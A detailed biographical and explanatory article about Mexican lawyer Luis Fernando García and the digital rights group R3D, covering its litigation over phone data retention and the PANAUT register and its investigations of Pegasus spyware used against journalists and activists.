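# Luis Fernando García, Mexican digital rights lawyer and co-founder of R3D

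## Legal training and the founding of R3D

Luis Fernando García Muñoz is a Mexican lawyer who specialises in human rights and digital technologies. He is a senior researcher at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates digital surveillance. He co-founded Red en Defensa de los Derechos Digitales (Network in Defence of Digital Rights), known as R3D, and is its former executive director. R3D is a Mexican non-profit that defends digital rights, which are mostly old rights, such as privacy and free expression, applied to the internet, telephones and data. It grew out of two fights over legislation in 2013 and 2014, one about phone location data in criminal investigations and the other about a new telecommunications law.

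### Education and early work

García earned his law degree at the Universidad Iberoamericana, a private university in Mexico City, then studied international human rights law at Lund University in Sweden. Sources disagree on whether he finished at Lund. The biographical note in his 2015 report with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, lists him as a master's candidate (García, 2015). *Vigilancia Estatal de las Comunicaciones y Protección de los Derechos Fundamentales*, his August 2016 report on state surveillance, also lists him as a candidate (García, 2016), as does the Citizen Lab, his present employer. The International Journalism Festival, however, credited him with the completed degree in 2024. The "candidate" entries probably deserve more weight, since two come from his own reports and the third from his employer. The discrepancy would make sense if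 he finished the courses but never submitted a thesis, though nobody has confirmed this on record.

There is also little on record about what García did before R3D or why he turned to digital rights. The fullest history of the organisation's beginnings is *La trayectoria del movimiento #YoSoy132* (Ortega Barragán, 2021), a master's thesis from the National Autonomous University of Mexico. It draws on interviews with co-founder Carlos Brito and two later staff members, but not with García, so most of what follows is Brito's recollection about six years after the events.

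Brito met García at a three-day digital rights workshop in Buenos Aires, which Brito attended on a scholarship. Brito recalls that García had just returned from a master's course in Sweden, also funded by a scholarship. José Flores, a journalist who later joined R3D, told Ortega Barragán that he got to know García while covering events connected with the 2012 student movement, and that García guided him through the legal side of the subject. So García already had some standing as a specialist before he ran an organisation.

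### #YoSoy132 and its demands on the media

The student movement began at García's old university. On 11 May 2012 students at the Iberoamericana protested against a visit by Enrique Peña Nieto, then a candidate for president. Politicians from the parties backing him blamed followers of his rival Andrés Manuel López Obrador, and some newspapers reported that outsiders had sabotaged the event. A few days later 131 students posted a video in which they held up their student cards. Supporters counted themselves as the 132nd, and "#YoSoy132" ("I am 132") became the name of a national movement that demanded, among other things, more democratic media.

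It was not obvious what that demand meant in practice, and critics made fun of it. Brito, a spokesperson for the movement, recalled radio presenters joking that the students wanted the electoral authority to hold a daily vote on which reporter to send where. So between August and November 2012, he and others drafted fourteen points of media policy, which the movement's assembly adopted. Brito called the democratisation of the media a horizon more than a goal, but he wanted a list that people could later use to check what had become of it.

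Peña Nieto won the election and took office on 1 December 2012. Police arrested protesters that day, and activists who defended the detainees began arguing about free expression and the right to protest. They also set up a website that collected videos, photographs and testimony about the day. More protests followed in 2013 against the new government's education, energy and labour reforms. Brito remembers the policing that autumn as the worst of the period.

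Ortega Barragán counts R3D among seven main organisations that derive from #YoSoy132, and names two of its founders, Brito and the lawyer Vladimir Chorny, as participants in the movement, but does not name García as one. No source places García at the May 2012 protest at the Iberoamericana, although he has a degree from the university. R3D's link to #YoSoy132 therefore comes from Brito and Chorny and the media agenda they brought with them. As far as the record shows, García contributed his training in human rights law.

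### Location data and the telecommunications reform

In late 2013, Congress was debating a national code of criminal procedure. Article 303 dealt with mobile phone location and metadata (data such as who called whom, when and from where, but not the content of the communication). Ortega Barragán records that R3D's founders joined the discussion because they saw the article as a breach of privacy. R3D has dated its privacy work from the same debate in a description of itself that the charity directory PVAngels reprints in English.

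The Supreme Court's *Geolocalización de equipos de comunicación móvil, en tiempo real* (2015), published with the National University, deals with tracking phones in real time to investigate organised crime, drug offences, kidnapping, extortion and threats. Such powers are useful in urgent cases like kidnappings, where hours matter. But a phone's movements also reveal where its owner sleeps, whom they visit and which protest they attended, and in a year of mass arrests it was plausible that the powers would be used to find this out.

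The telecommunications reform was more awkward for former members of #YoSoy132, because the government had taken up some of their demands. The constitutional amendment of 2013 created an autonomous regulator, the Instituto Federal de Telecomunicaciones (IFT), and made internet access a constitutional right. According to *Glimpse* (2025), a publication of the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, Mexico was the first country in the region to recognise that right explicitly. Critics objected that legislators had drafted the reform without the public, that it left out community media, and that it endangered net neutrality, the principle that internet providers treat all traffic alike. Some of Brito's companions rejected the entire reform as a trap. Brito thought the constitutional text was sound but expected problems in the secondary law, the statute Congress would have to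 pass to implement the amendment.

García judged the amendment similarly, at least in hindsight. He and his R3D colleague Danya Centeno told the editors of Letras Libres in *Conversación con la Red en Defensa de los Derechos Digitales (R3D)* (2018) that it was a good advance but had not been put into practice. In their view, the constitution pointed towards universal connection, but the government had read it narrowly and left the work to private companies, which had no commercial reason to connect places that lacked service.

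Around the turn of 2014, two events brought Brito and García into the fight over the secondary law. The website about the arrests of 1 December went offline. According to Brito, the Mexican government had asked the United States government to have it removed, and the American authorities passed the request to GoDaddy, the Arizona company that provided the site's internet services. García wrote about the case, which Brito was then denouncing in public, in an essay called "Political Internet censorship: a reality in Mexico". *Digital Rights* (Magrani, 2018) later collected the essay from a Latin American newsletter. It is García's earliest writing on the subject among the sources cited here.

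A draft of the secondary law leaked in January 2014, less than a month after the takedown. It was the first Mexican bill to put telecommunications and broadcasting under one statute. Brito read it and saw that it would give the state the power to impose the kind of censorship he had just been complaining about. He and his colleagues set the GoDaddy case aside to focus on the bill.

### Registering R3D for the Senate hearings

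The Senate was to hold hearings on the secondary law, and Javier Lozano, the senator who chaired the committee handling the text, would hear only organisations. Brito found that existing human rights groups either did not care about the topic or did not know it well. He told Ortega Barragán that the answer was "let's make one". They wanted a plain, descriptive name and chose "network" because they hoped to gather several collectives under it. R3D has always been a single organisation, however, and Brito admitted that the name confuses everyone.

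They registered R3D with the Senate. Brito said the Senate had to let them in because the whole industry was coming, including the broadcasters Televisa and TV Azteca and the telephone company Telmex. Few civil society groups attended, and those that did had come mainly to talk about broadcast television. Almost nobody else at the hearings spoke for internet users. This mattered more for R3D's future than anything its founders said there, because it meant a group with almost no staff or track record could become a recognised voice on the subject in a few months.

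Accounts differ on how many people founded R3D. Ortega Barragán names Brito, Chorny and García as the three who decided on the registration. Brito spoke of founding the organisation with "three other companions", but did not name the fourth founder. Elsewhere in the thesis, Brito and García decide to create R3D, and it starts with two members. These versions would be consistent if two people did the daily work while one or two more helped to set it up, but that is a guess. Chorny remained involved after the hearings, and wrote R3D's national report on internet rights with García, in *Examinando los derechos y las libertades en internet en Latinoamérica*, for the Association for Progressive Communications, an international network.

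The founding date is also unclear. Brito says 2014, and the Senate registration supports that, but R3D's work on the criminal procedure code came earlier, at the end of 2013. In a May 2017 interview, Access Now's *Spyware in Mexico*, García called R3D "a young organization that started just two years ago", which would mean 2015. He may have been counting from when R3D had money or an office, or he may have been rounding.

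One document suggests that R3D was still informal in late 2014. On 12 November the IFT opened a consultation on draft guidelines for how telephone companies should cooperate with the security and justice authorities. In *Consulta pública del Anteproyecto de Lineamientos de Colaboración*, García Muñoz replied in his own name and then set out the changes that R3D considered indispensable. A lawyer for an established association would normally sign for the association, as García did in later years, when R3D appeared in court as a registered civil association. Registering for a Senate hearing requires much less formality, and 2014 is best taken as the year R3D went public under its name, not necessarily the year it was legally incorporated.

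### The legal tools

Congress passed the telecommunications law in 2014. R3D had won some changes, by Brito's account, but the provisions on the surveillance of private communications remained, and García warned in his November submission that they gravely threatened privacy. Brito kept going partly out of pride, because older activists had dismissed the students of 2012 as posh kids who would give up and go home. He and his colleagues followed the bill through the final debate and challenged it in court once it became law.

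They could themselves file an amparo, a Mexican lawsuit in which a person asks a federal court for protection against a law or official act that violates constitutional rights. The claimant has to show that the law or act affects them. If the court agrees, it orders the authority to stop or to remedy the violation, and the ruling ordinarily protects only the claimant. The losing side can ask a higher federal court to review the decision, so a case can take a long time. R3D sued to make the Ministry of National Defence hand over its contracts for the spyware Pegasus. R3D reports that an appeal court confirmed the amparo after four years of litigation, and that the ministry had still not complied. The organisation has also brought amparos against statutes, including, according to R3D's *Reforma al Código Fiscal pretende acceso permanente a datos de plataformas digitales*, a package of laws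 that widened the government's surveillance powers.

The amparos against the telecommunications law mostly failed. Brito said "they batted us away" except for one case, which went on to the inter-American human rights system.

An action of unconstitutionality reaches further because it challenges a law directly before the Supreme Court, which can strike the law down nationwide without anyone having to show an injury. Only certain public bodies and legislative minorities can bring one, so a group like R3D cannot. In 2014, Brito and his colleagues could therefore only campaign for others to file a challenge, and they pressed the National Human Rights Commission in particular.

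When a public body files a challenge, people who are not parties to the case can submit a written argument called an amicus curiae ("friend of the court") brief, which the judges are free to ignore. García signed at least two of these for R3D. In one, he told the Supreme Court that the purpose was to help it resolve challenges that the Human Rights Commission and the Senate had filed in 2020. In the other, he presented legal arguments from several civil society organisations to help the Court with two challenges from 2021, one by a group of senators and one by INAI, the national institute for transparency and data protection. Such briefs are an inexpensive way for a small organisation to take part in a case with national effect, but only after somebody with the right to sue has done so.

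These choices follow a policy of strategic litigation, which means bringing a case to change a law or practice for everyone, not just the person who sues. Any of the procedures above can be used for this. One example is a 2016 dispute over people using data protection law to make Google remove search results about them, which in some cases were news reports on corruption. In August 2016, R3D announced that a court had annulled an INAI decision on this supposed "right to be forgotten". The ruling concerned one decision, but any publication whose stories a politician wanted hidden could use the same argument.

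Privacy International, a British campaign group, lists strategic litigation among R3D's methods, along with policy research, advocacy and campaigns. Ortega Barragán treats the research as the basis for the other methods because it supplies evidence for the lawsuits and material for the campaigns. Brito boasted that R3D had beaten the civilian intelligence agency, the Senate, the president's legal office and several state legislatures, though he did not list the cases. Each suit needs a claimant with standing and lawyers who know both constitutional law and telecommunications, and R3D's staff told Ortega Barragán that people with that training were hard to find.

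## Court cases on data retention and the mobile phone register

The surveillance provisions that remained in the 2014 telecommunications law included a requirement that phone companies store every customer's metadata for 24 months. *Derecho a la inviolabilidad de las comunicaciones privadas y geolocalización* (De la Rosa Xochitiotzi, Medina Amaya and Flores González, 2024), a digest of case law published by the Supreme Court, reprints the article that lists what the companies had to keep. For each call or message, they had to record the number dialled, the date, time and duration, the codes that identify the device, and the phone's location. They also had to keep the subscriber's name and address. For the first twelve months, the authorities had to be able to consult the data in real time. For the next twelve, the companies had 48 hours to answer a request.

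If a newspaper reporter makes or receives ten calls and messages a day, her phone company holds about 7,300 entries on her after two years. Without listening to any of her calls, someone with these entries can tell where she lives from where she calls late at night and early in the morning. If the same number calls her two days before each of her stories about a police unit, it probably belongs to her source, and the company that serves that number has the source's name on file. A few calls to a cancer clinic, then regular afternoons in the clinic's neighbourhood, suggest an illness that she may have kept from her employer.

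### The amparo against the telecommunications law

R3D challenged articles 189 and 190 of the law on behalf of a coalition of journalists, human rights groups and students, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). The case reached the Second Chamber of the Supreme Court on appeal, as amparo en revisión 964/2015.

While the chamber was working through a group of such appeals, R3D and 17 other organisations published a statement, *La Suprema Corte debe proteger el derecho a la privacidad* (2016). They argued that the law treated the whole population as suspects, and pointed out that the Court of Justice of the European Union had struck down a similar retention rule in 2014. They also objected that the law did not make clear which authorities could ask for the data or in what circumstances, and did not explicitly require a judge's approval for every form of surveillance. They warned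 that officials, often in league with criminal groups, could use the data to spy on journalists and political opponents.

On 4 May 2016 the Second Chamber denied the amparo. Global Voices' *#LeyTelecom* (2016) reported the decision as an endorsement of indiscriminate retention, and quoted R3D's announcement that it would sue Mexico in the inter-American human rights system. This is presumably the one case that Brito said had gone to that system. But the Court had not yet released the details of its judgment, which were more favourable to R3D than the first reports suggested.

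The Court's digest gives the reasoning for a related case, 937/2015, which the chamber had decided on 13 April, and lists R3D's case among those decided for similar reasons. The judges treated storing data and delivering it to the authorities as two separate intrusions into private life. R3D lost on storage, but the judges set limits on delivery that were not in the law.

To decide whether storage was acceptable, they used a four-step proportionality test:

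- **Legitimate aim.** The measure must pursue something the constitution allows. The judges accepted the investigation of crimes committed by phone.
- **Suitability.** It must help to achieve that aim. They held that it did, because the records show who called whom, when and from where.
- **Necessity.** No equally effective but less harmful measure may be available. They held that nothing else would give investigators a history of past calls.
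- **Proportionality in the strict sense.** The benefit must justify the harm. They held that it did, since companies generate most of the data automatically and officials could use it only after an authorised request.

The third step is the weakest. De la Rosa Xochitiotzi and colleagues report that in another retention case that November, the chamber admitted that less restrictive investigative tools existed but said that only retention produced a call history. But if the goal is a history of everyone's calls, only storing everyone's call records can achieve it. The judges still had a practical point, because after a kidnapping the useful records may be of calls the kidnappers made the week before, when nobody had reason to ask a company to save them.

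The judges were much stricter about giving the data to authorities. Officials can use the records to build a profile of a person's relationships and main activities, so the chamber treated access as an interception of private communications. Under article 16 of the constitution, only a federal judge can authorise such an interception. The authority must justify its request, name the people whose data it wants and specify the period. A judge cannot grant access for electoral, tax, commercial, civil, labour or administrative matters, and evidence obtained without authorisation has no value in court.

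R3D lost the case but obtained much of what it wanted on access. In 2010, the same chamber had considered an earlier law with a twelve-month retention period and held unanimously that the authorities needed no court order to get call records, because the records did not include the content of conversations. The chamber had already changed its position three weeks before the R3D ruling, in somebody else's case, so R3D cannot take sole credit for the change. The limits described in the digest apply to stored data, and Global Voices reported that the ruling still allowed the authorities to track phones in real time without adequate judicial oversight.

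The Court ruled on real-time tracking again in March 2018, when the full bench struck down the first paragraph of article 303 of the criminal procedure code, the article R3D's founders had opposed in 2013. One problem was that the law did not specify the crimes for which prosecutors could use tracking.

A kidnapping case later tested the rule on stored data. In May 2017 several men kidnapped a man from his home and collected 265,800 pesos from his family. Investigators obtained call records for the phones involved, partly with the approval of a state judge. One man was sentenced to 58 years in prison, and he argued that only a federal judge could have authorised the requests for the records. The victim appealed against a ruling in the convicted man's favour, arguing that call logs were merely technical records. In November 2023 the Court's First Chamber sided with the convicted man on this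 point, by three votes, and sent the case back to a lower court for a new decision. The safeguard R3D had wanted for journalists also protects people accused of serious crimes.

It is also unclear how well the authorities follow the rule. R3D's *Análisis técnico y propuestas respecto del Dictamen de Ley Federal de Telecomunicaciones*, on a 2025 bill, cites three R3D reports as evidence that authorities with no legal power to do so had obtained stored data and tracked phones. Officials can easily ignore a limit that exists only in court judgments, and phone company staff can easily miss it.

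### The mobile phone register

R3D won a clearer victory in August 2016 in the "right to be forgotten" case against INAI, the transparency institute, though the two were on the same side five years later.

In April 2021 Congress amended the telecommunications law to create a national register of mobile phone users, the Padrón Nacional de Usuarios de Telefonía Móvil (PANAUT), to be run by the telecommunications regulator, the IFT. *Se presenta escrito en calidad de amicus curiae*, a brief García Muñoz signed for R3D and 12 other organisations, listed what each user would have to hand over: name, nationality, an official identity number, proof of address and biometric data such as fingerprints. Anyone who refused would be unable to get a line, or would lose their existing one with no right to reactivate it. Security and justice authorities could consult the register, and the law did not require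 them to ask a judge first.

The government argued that the register would help the authorities solve crimes by linking every line to an identified person. Its main example was extortion. A victim threatened from a prepaid number often has nothing to give the police except the number, and a register would at least supply a name. Kidnappers also negotiate ransoms by phone. The argument has some merit, but criminals can use stolen phones or register lines in other people's names.

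Mexico had also tried an earlier register, RENAUT, to combat kidnapping and extortion. *Acción de inconstitucionalidad 82/2021 y su acumulada 86/2021* (2022), the Supreme Court's judgment on PANAUT, summarises INAI's account of it. According to INAI, legislators repealed RENAUT because people distrusted it and it did not work, and somebody had breached its databases and sold the contents. INAI added that most extortionists used prepaid lines, so collecting contract customers' data made no sense. It also calculated that the 8,380 extortion complaints of 2020 corresponded to 0.0068 per cent of mobile lines. (The legal complaint gives the number of lines as 22 million, but the percentage implies about 123 million.) That figure understates the problem because it omits unreported extortion, though even a much larger number would involve a small share of the population.

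INAI and a group of senators brought the challenge (actions of unconstitutionality 82/2021 and 86/2021). R3D only advised the Court, through a brief in which García Muñoz argued that the compulsory collection of sensitive data failed the tests of legality, suitability, necessity and proportionality. He also cited the legal duty to assess the effect on privacy before introducing a system that processes personal data on a large scale.

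A more urgent problem was that the law's deadlines might run out before the Court reached a decision. The IFT had separately brought a constitutional controversy, a suit between public bodies over their powers. In June 2021 Justice Norma Lucía Piña Hernández granted the regulator a suspension but refused to suspend the law itself. In *Se presenta escrito en calidad de Amicus Curiae*, García Muñoz asked the First Chamber to go further. He pointed out that existing customers had two years from April 2021 to register, and that this period was still running even though the regulator's work had stopped. When it ended, the IFT would have to order companies to cancel unregistered lines.

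In the same brief, García also objected that Congress had left the IFT to decide which biometric data, such as fingerprints, people would have to provide. He argued that the constitution requires such a decision to be made by statute, so Congress could not pass it to a regulator. In October 2021 the First Chamber confirmed the IFT's suspension by four votes to one. The IFT announced that it had left the register out of its budget request for 2022, so there was still no working register when the full Court took up the main case.

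The Court ruled on 25 and 26 April 2022, striking down the whole decree by nine votes. The justices used the same proportionality test as in the retention case, but this time the measure failed at the third step. They accepted that fighting crime was a legitimate aim and that a register could help somewhat, so they rejected INAI's argument that it would be useless. But the authorities could already intercept a suspect's communications, track a phone or request stored data from the companies. Those measures involved particular people, required a judge's approval and lasted for a limited time. PANAUT would have collected intimate data from almost everyone and given it directly to the state, with no date for deleting it.

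One of the Court's reasons for rejecting the register, which R3D had opposed, was the retention system that R3D had failed to overturn in 2016. The justices described the delivery of stored data as a milder alternative, partly because a judge had to authorise it, as the Second Chamber had required in 2016. But they also treated mass retention as a normal part of criminal investigation, which will make it harder for R3D to persuade a later court that the practice is unconstitutional.

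The justices also found that the decree contained no real safeguards for the database. They said Congress should have put minimum standards of protection in the law itself and had failed to carry out an impact assessment. These points are close to García's, but INAI had made the necessity argument in its own complaint, and the court would probably have ruled the same way without R3D's brief.

The two justices outside the majority, Ana Margarita Ríos Farjat and Alberto Pérez Dayán, wanted to keep a simpler register of names and numbers. But all eleven justices voted to strike down the biometric requirement and the clause that let authorities consult the data.

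### The 2025 laws

The ruling applied to PANAUT and did not prohibit every future register. El Cronista's *Adiós padrón de usuarios de telefonía móvil* corrected social media posts that confused PANAUT with a newer scheme for the compulsory registration of phone lines and said the Court had struck down the newer one. A court considering the newer scheme would have to ask what data it collects, who holds them and for how long, since the answers decided the 2022 case.

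Compulsory identification returned in 2025 alongside a wider package of surveillance laws. According to El Cronista's *Netflix, Amazon y Uber en la mira*, the telecommunications bill would have required digital platforms as well as phone companies to give user data to the authorities, with short deadlines and large fines. Its sponsors paused it after widespread criticism.

R3D found that the bill's articles 159 and 160 copied the old articles 189 and 190 almost unchanged. Retention would stay at 24 months, and the text still did not explicitly require a judge's prior approval for access. The draft thus left out the limits the Court had set nine years earlier, in 2016.

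R3D proposed that, instead of storing everyone's records, companies save data on specific lines when an authority ordered them to, for a limited period that the authority could extend. It cited a European Parliament study which found that the absence of general retention had no statistically relevant effect on the investigation of crime. The proposal would spare most people from mandatory retention, but it does not fully answer the judges' point about the week before a kidnapping, because an order to save data cannot recover records that a company has already deleted. R3D acknowledged that Mexican prosecutors work so poorly that they might send their orders too late, so it suggested keeping the existing system for two more years while the state strengthened their offices.

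García publicly criticised the 2025 package in June of that year, after he had left R3D. The amparos against it are R3D's, not García's. They are a weaker tool than the action that ended PANAUT, but even a defeat can produce limits that other courts later apply, as happened with the retention case.

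## Investigations of Pegasus spyware in Mexico

Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, gives its operator access to practically everything on a target's phone, including messages in encrypted apps, and lets the operator secretly turn on the microphone and camera. NSO says that it sells only to governments, for preventing and investigating crime and terrorism. The Supreme Court's limits on stored phone data only work if the authorities have to ask a phone company for the data. Authorities using Pegasus don't have to ask, so nobody outside the agency can check whether a judge approved the surveillance.

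### How an investigation works

R3D's investigations grew out of a case the Citizen Lab described in August 2016, an attempt to infect the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights defender in the United Arab Emirates. The Citizen Lab also listed web addresses that Pegasus operators used as bait, many of which imitated news sites, phone companies and social networks. More of these addresses were linked to Mexico than to any other country.

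According to R3D's *Gobierno Espía* (2017), R3D and SocialTIC, a Mexican group that promotes digital technology, contacted the Citizen Lab through Access Now, an international digital rights organisation. They suspected somebody had used Pegasus against two activists and a scientist who had campaigned for Mexico's tax on sugary drinks. In February 2017 the Citizen Lab reported that the three had received links to NSO's servers.

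Later investigations followed roughly the same steps. A target reported a strange text message or learned of the danger in another way, such as a warning from Apple. R3D and its partners collected the evidence, and the Citizen Lab checked whether a link led to a known NSO server or whether the phone contained traces of Pegasus. These checks could show that somebody had used the spyware, but usually not who. To find out who, R3D and its partners compared the dates of the attacks with what the target was working on at the time, and searched contracts, leaked papers and replies to information requests for evidence of a purchase.

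García's own role is less clearly documented than R3D's. *Reckless Exploit* (Scott-Railton, Marczak et al., 2017), the Citizen Lab's report on the second group of Mexican cases, gives him special thanks for supporting the investigation but does not specify what he did. He presented the evidence in public in 2022 and argued in the press about the army's contracts. The technical findings came from R3D and the Citizen Lab as organisations, and nobody credits García personally with examining phones.

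### Gobierno Espía

On 19 June 2017 R3D, SocialTIC and the free expression group Article 19 released *Gobierno Espía* ("Spying Government"), and the Citizen Lab published its technical report the same day. They had confirmed that twelve people received more than 76 text messages with links to NSO's servers between January 2015 and the summer of 2016.

Most of the twelve were journalists or worked for groups that investigated corruption and abuses by the state. Carmen Aristegui, who had first reported the "Casa Blanca" scandal involving President Peña Nieto, received messages, as did two of her colleagues and her son, who was a minor. Carlos Loret de Mola, a presenter at the broadcaster Televisa, and two journalists at the group Mexicans Against Corruption and Impunity also received them. The others were two staff members of a policy institute and three senior staff of Centro Prodh, a human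 rights centre founded by the Jesuits.

The senders used fake alerts about abducted children, bogus phone bills and sexual taunts to frighten or provoke people into tapping a link. While Aristegui's son was in the United States, he received a message that appeared to come from the United States embassy. Scott-Railton and colleagues presume the senders wanted to reach his mother through him.

R3D and its Mexican partners added a chronology of what each target was doing when the messages arrived. On 20 April 2016, for example, Centro Prodh's director, Mario Patrón, received a text about the government outmanoeuvring a group of international experts. The experts were helping to investigate the disappearance of 43 students from the Ayotzinapa teachers' college in 2014, and Patrón was their main intermediary with the federal government. That day, Argentine forensic specialists published findings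 that contradicted the official account of what had happened to the students' bodies. The sender evidently knew what would interest Patrón, but the case was in the news, so the text alone does not show that the sender worked for the government.

R3D had other grounds for blaming the federal government. The messages to different targets used the same infrastructure and sometimes similar wording, and they increased when the targets were in conflict with federal authorities. At least three federal bodies had bought Pegasus: the Ministry of National Defence (Sedena), the Attorney General's Office and the civilian intelligence agency. The Citizen Lab believed that one or more of NSO's government customers in Mexico had probably sent the messages, but it had no conclusive evidence against a particular agency.

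The 2017 findings also proved only attempted infections, because a text message does not show that the recipient tapped the link or that the infection worked. For the next investigation, the Citizen Lab examined the phone of the journalist Ricardo Raphael and found that a text message from May 2016 had led to a lasting infection.

Federal authorities denounced the surveillance and opened an investigation, according to Mexico News Daily's *Phones belonging to colleagues of slain journalist were targeted with spyware*. Some of the targets had filed a criminal complaint on the day the reports came out, which went to a special prosecutor for crimes against free expression in the Attorney General's Office. That office had bought Pegasus, so a serious inquiry would have had to examine the prosecutor's own institution. By March 2019 the Citizen Lab had documented 25 cases in Mexico.

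### Ejército Espía and the evidence against the army

Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who became president in December 2018, promised to end the spying. In 2019 he said that his government had not bought systems for intercepting communications. In 2021 an international group of journalists reported that, under Peña Nieto, Pegasus operators might have selected at least 50 people close to López Obrador for surveillance, including his wife and children. In August 2021 López Obrador said that his government no longer had any relationship with NSO.

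In October 2022, R3D and its partners published *Ejército Espía* ("Spying Army"), an investigation with the news outlets Animal Político, Aristegui Noticias and Proceso into three cases from Andrés Manuel López Obrador's presidency. This time they had proof of infection. Newer versions of Pegasus exploit flaws in a phone's software without requiring the owner to tap anything, so there may be no suspicious message to find. With the owners' consent, investigators instead looked for traces the spyware had left on the phones. According to Citizen Lab's *New Pegasus Spyware Abuses Identified in Mexico* (2022), R3D identified the infections with the Lab's technical support, and the Lab validated them with high confidence.

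The table gives the approximate infection dates for these three cases and three that the Citizen Lab confirmed later.

| Target | Work | Infections found |
|---|---|---|
| Ricardo Raphael | Journalist and author | 30 October, 7 and 16 November 2019; 27 December 2020 |
| Raymundo Ramos | Human rights defender in Tamaulipas | 28 August, 2 and 3 September 2020 |
| Unnamed journalist | Animal Político | 10 June 2021 |
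| Agustín Basave Alanís | Opposition member of Congress | Between 5 and 11 September 2021 |
| Santiago Aguirre | Director of Centro Prodh | 22 June and 13 July 2022 |
| María Luisa Aguilar | International coordinator of Centro Prodh | 23 June, 24 and 29 September 2022 |

The forensic evidence could not show which NSO customer was responsible. Citizen Lab noted that the first three targets would interest parts of the Mexican government and, in some cases, drug cartels. If NSO sells only to governments, a cartel would presumably have needed help from an official.

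The partners suspected the army because all three targets had worked on abuses by the armed forces. Ramos had spent years documenting killings and disappearances in Tamaulipas, on the northern border. The first infection came days after the newspaper El Universal published a video in which a soldier ordered the killing of someone who had survived a shooting. The Animal Político journalist's phone was infected on the day the site published a story about military abuses. The journalist belonged to at least 25 group chats with colleagues, so the spyware exposed much of the newsroom.

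The case against Sedena also rests on documents involving a company called Comercializadora Antsua. R3D, Article 19 and SocialTIC's *Ejército Espía* describes a letter, reportedly found by prosecutors in a search, in which NSO authorised Antsua to act as its exclusive representative before Sedena until 31 December 2019. Army emails leaked by the hacker group Guacamaya show that Sedena bought a "Remote Information Monitoring Service" from Antsua in April 2019. Sedena had told R3D in December 2019 that it could find no record of a contract with Antsua, and in May 2022 it told prosecutors that it had never signed one.

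The 2019 purchase seems likely to have been Pegasus, although the service's name does not include the word "Pegasus". In 2016, Sedena had paid for a service with the same name from another company in the network that sold Pegasus in Mexico, and journalists published a record of a transfer from that company to NSO.

Sedena paid Antsua about 140 million pesos between April and December 2019, and the known financial guarantee for the contract ran to the end of 2020. The infections of Raphael and Ramos fall within that period, but the attack on the Animal Político journalist came about five months after it ended. In 2022, the partners concluded that there was a "high degree of probability" that the army was behind the attacks, which was reasonable given the evidence they had.

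López Obrador rejected the accusation of spying. "We're not the same as the previous [governments]," he said, according to Mexico News Daily's *Journalists and NGOs file spyware criminal complaint against Defense Ministry*. He added that the army did intelligence work, not spying. In a statement on 5 October 2022, Sedena admitted buying Pegasus, but for use between 2011 and 2013, and described that use as "intelligence actions".

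The partners replied the same day in R3D's *Exigimos al Gobierno y a la SEDENA probar sus descalificaciones* (2022). They pointed out that Sedena had not disputed the Antsua contract or the infections, and asked it to say whether the leaked documents were authentic. They also argued that the army had no legal power to intercept private communications, whatever it called the practice, and that by its own account it had not asked a judge for permission. This is a strong reply to the president's distinction between intelligence and spying, since an interception needs a federal judge's approval in either case.

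Much stronger evidence against Sedena appeared in March 2023, when the partners published a secret note headed "Raymundo Ramos activities". R3D, Article 19 and SocialTIC's *Centro Prodh nuevamente atacado con Pegasus* (2023) explains that the army's Military Intelligence Centre wrote the note for the defence minister on 2 September 2020. It described Ramos's conversations with journalists between 16 and 26 August. Another leaked document named the same centre as the end user of the system Sedena bought from Antsua.

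The first infection of Ramos's phone that the Citizen Lab found was around 28 August, two days after the last of the conversations, although the partners say that the conversations took place exactly when the phone was infected. Pegasus can copy messages already stored on a phone, however, and the Lab did not rule out earlier infections. The army could in theory have learned about the conversations in another way. But an intelligence unit that apparently had Pegasus was reporting on Ramos's private conversations in the same week that Pegasus infected his phone, and it is hard to think of an innocent explanation.

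### The second attack on Centro Prodh

In December 2022, Apple warned two members of Centro Prodh that "state-sponsored attackers" might have broken into their phones. The Citizen Lab examined the phones and, in April 2023, confirmed at least five infections during the previous year. One phone belonged to Santiago Aguirre, who had received Pegasus messages in 2016 and had since become the centre's director. He had joined the 2017 criminal complaint and let the prosecutors add his call records to their file.

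Centro Prodh represented the families of the Ayotzinapa students, and several of the infections came at important moments in its work on military abuses. The first known infection of Aguirre's phone was on or around 22 June 2022, the day of an event at a military base about killings and disappearances during Mexico's "dirty war". Aguilar's phone was infected around 29 September, when the international experts on Ayotzinapa presented a report in which they accused the army of withholding intelligence documents.

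The partners also blamed the army for this attack, but the evidence is less direct. Leaked papers show that military intelligence followed the centre's public statements and classed it as a "pressure group". The partners did not produce a note about the centre's private conversations like the one about Ramos. The forensic findings prove the infections. The army is the obvious suspect because of its interest in the centre, but the published documents do not show who ordered the infections.

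### Complaints without convictions

More criminal complaints followed in 2022 and 2023. Article 19 announced the 2022 complaint against Sedena just after *Ejército Espía* came out, but said it had little confidence that prosecutors would investigate independently. Raphael said he did not trust the attorney general.

They had reason for doubt, given how prosecutors had handled the 2017 complaint. The Citizen Lab's experts had advised prosecutors to examine the government's Pegasus servers, their activity logs and the list of people trained to use the system. These could have shown which agency attacked which phone. For years, however, prosecutors focused on asking the victims to hand over their phones. This was a poor way to investigate because the 2016 version of Pegasus hid its traces well. It also required journalists to give their contacts and messages to an institution they suspected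 of spying on them. In 2018 and 2019, the victims had to ask a judge to have prosecutors admit evidence and pursue other lines of inquiry.

The investigation led to one arrest, based on information from Aristegui's team. The man allegedly operated Pegasus at a company that acted as an intermediary between NSO and the Attorney General's Office. A judge ordered him to face proceedings for intercepting communications. By April 2023, he had not been tried, and prosecutors had made no progress in investigating the officials who might have given the instructions.

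Later that year, R3D said in *The right to privacy in Mexico*, a statement for a United Nations review of the country's human rights record, that none of the investigations had made significant progress. It asked for an international group of experts to take over the inquiry and for a moratorium on hacking tools until the law contained proper safeguards.

### The lawsuit over the Antsua contracts

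R3D had more success with a narrower demand, to see what Sedena had bought. It requested public versions of two contracts with Antsua, one from 2018 and one from 2019. Sedena answered that the contracts did not exist. (The later contract is numbered 1075 in the 2022 investigation and 1975 in the press, but these appear to be the same contract.)

García disputed that answer in a July 2024 interview with Carmen Aristegui. In the extract in Cámara de Diputados' *Entrevista / Luis Fernando García* (2024), he said that the army had repeatedly denied having contracts with Antsua between 2019 and 2021. The Guacamaya leak then produced signs that the contracts existed. García considered it more important that the federal audit office had confirmed the contracts, the payments and the amounts in response to R3D's information requests. Sedena had given the auditors these documents itself, so it could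 not dismiss them as forgeries, as it could the hacked papers.

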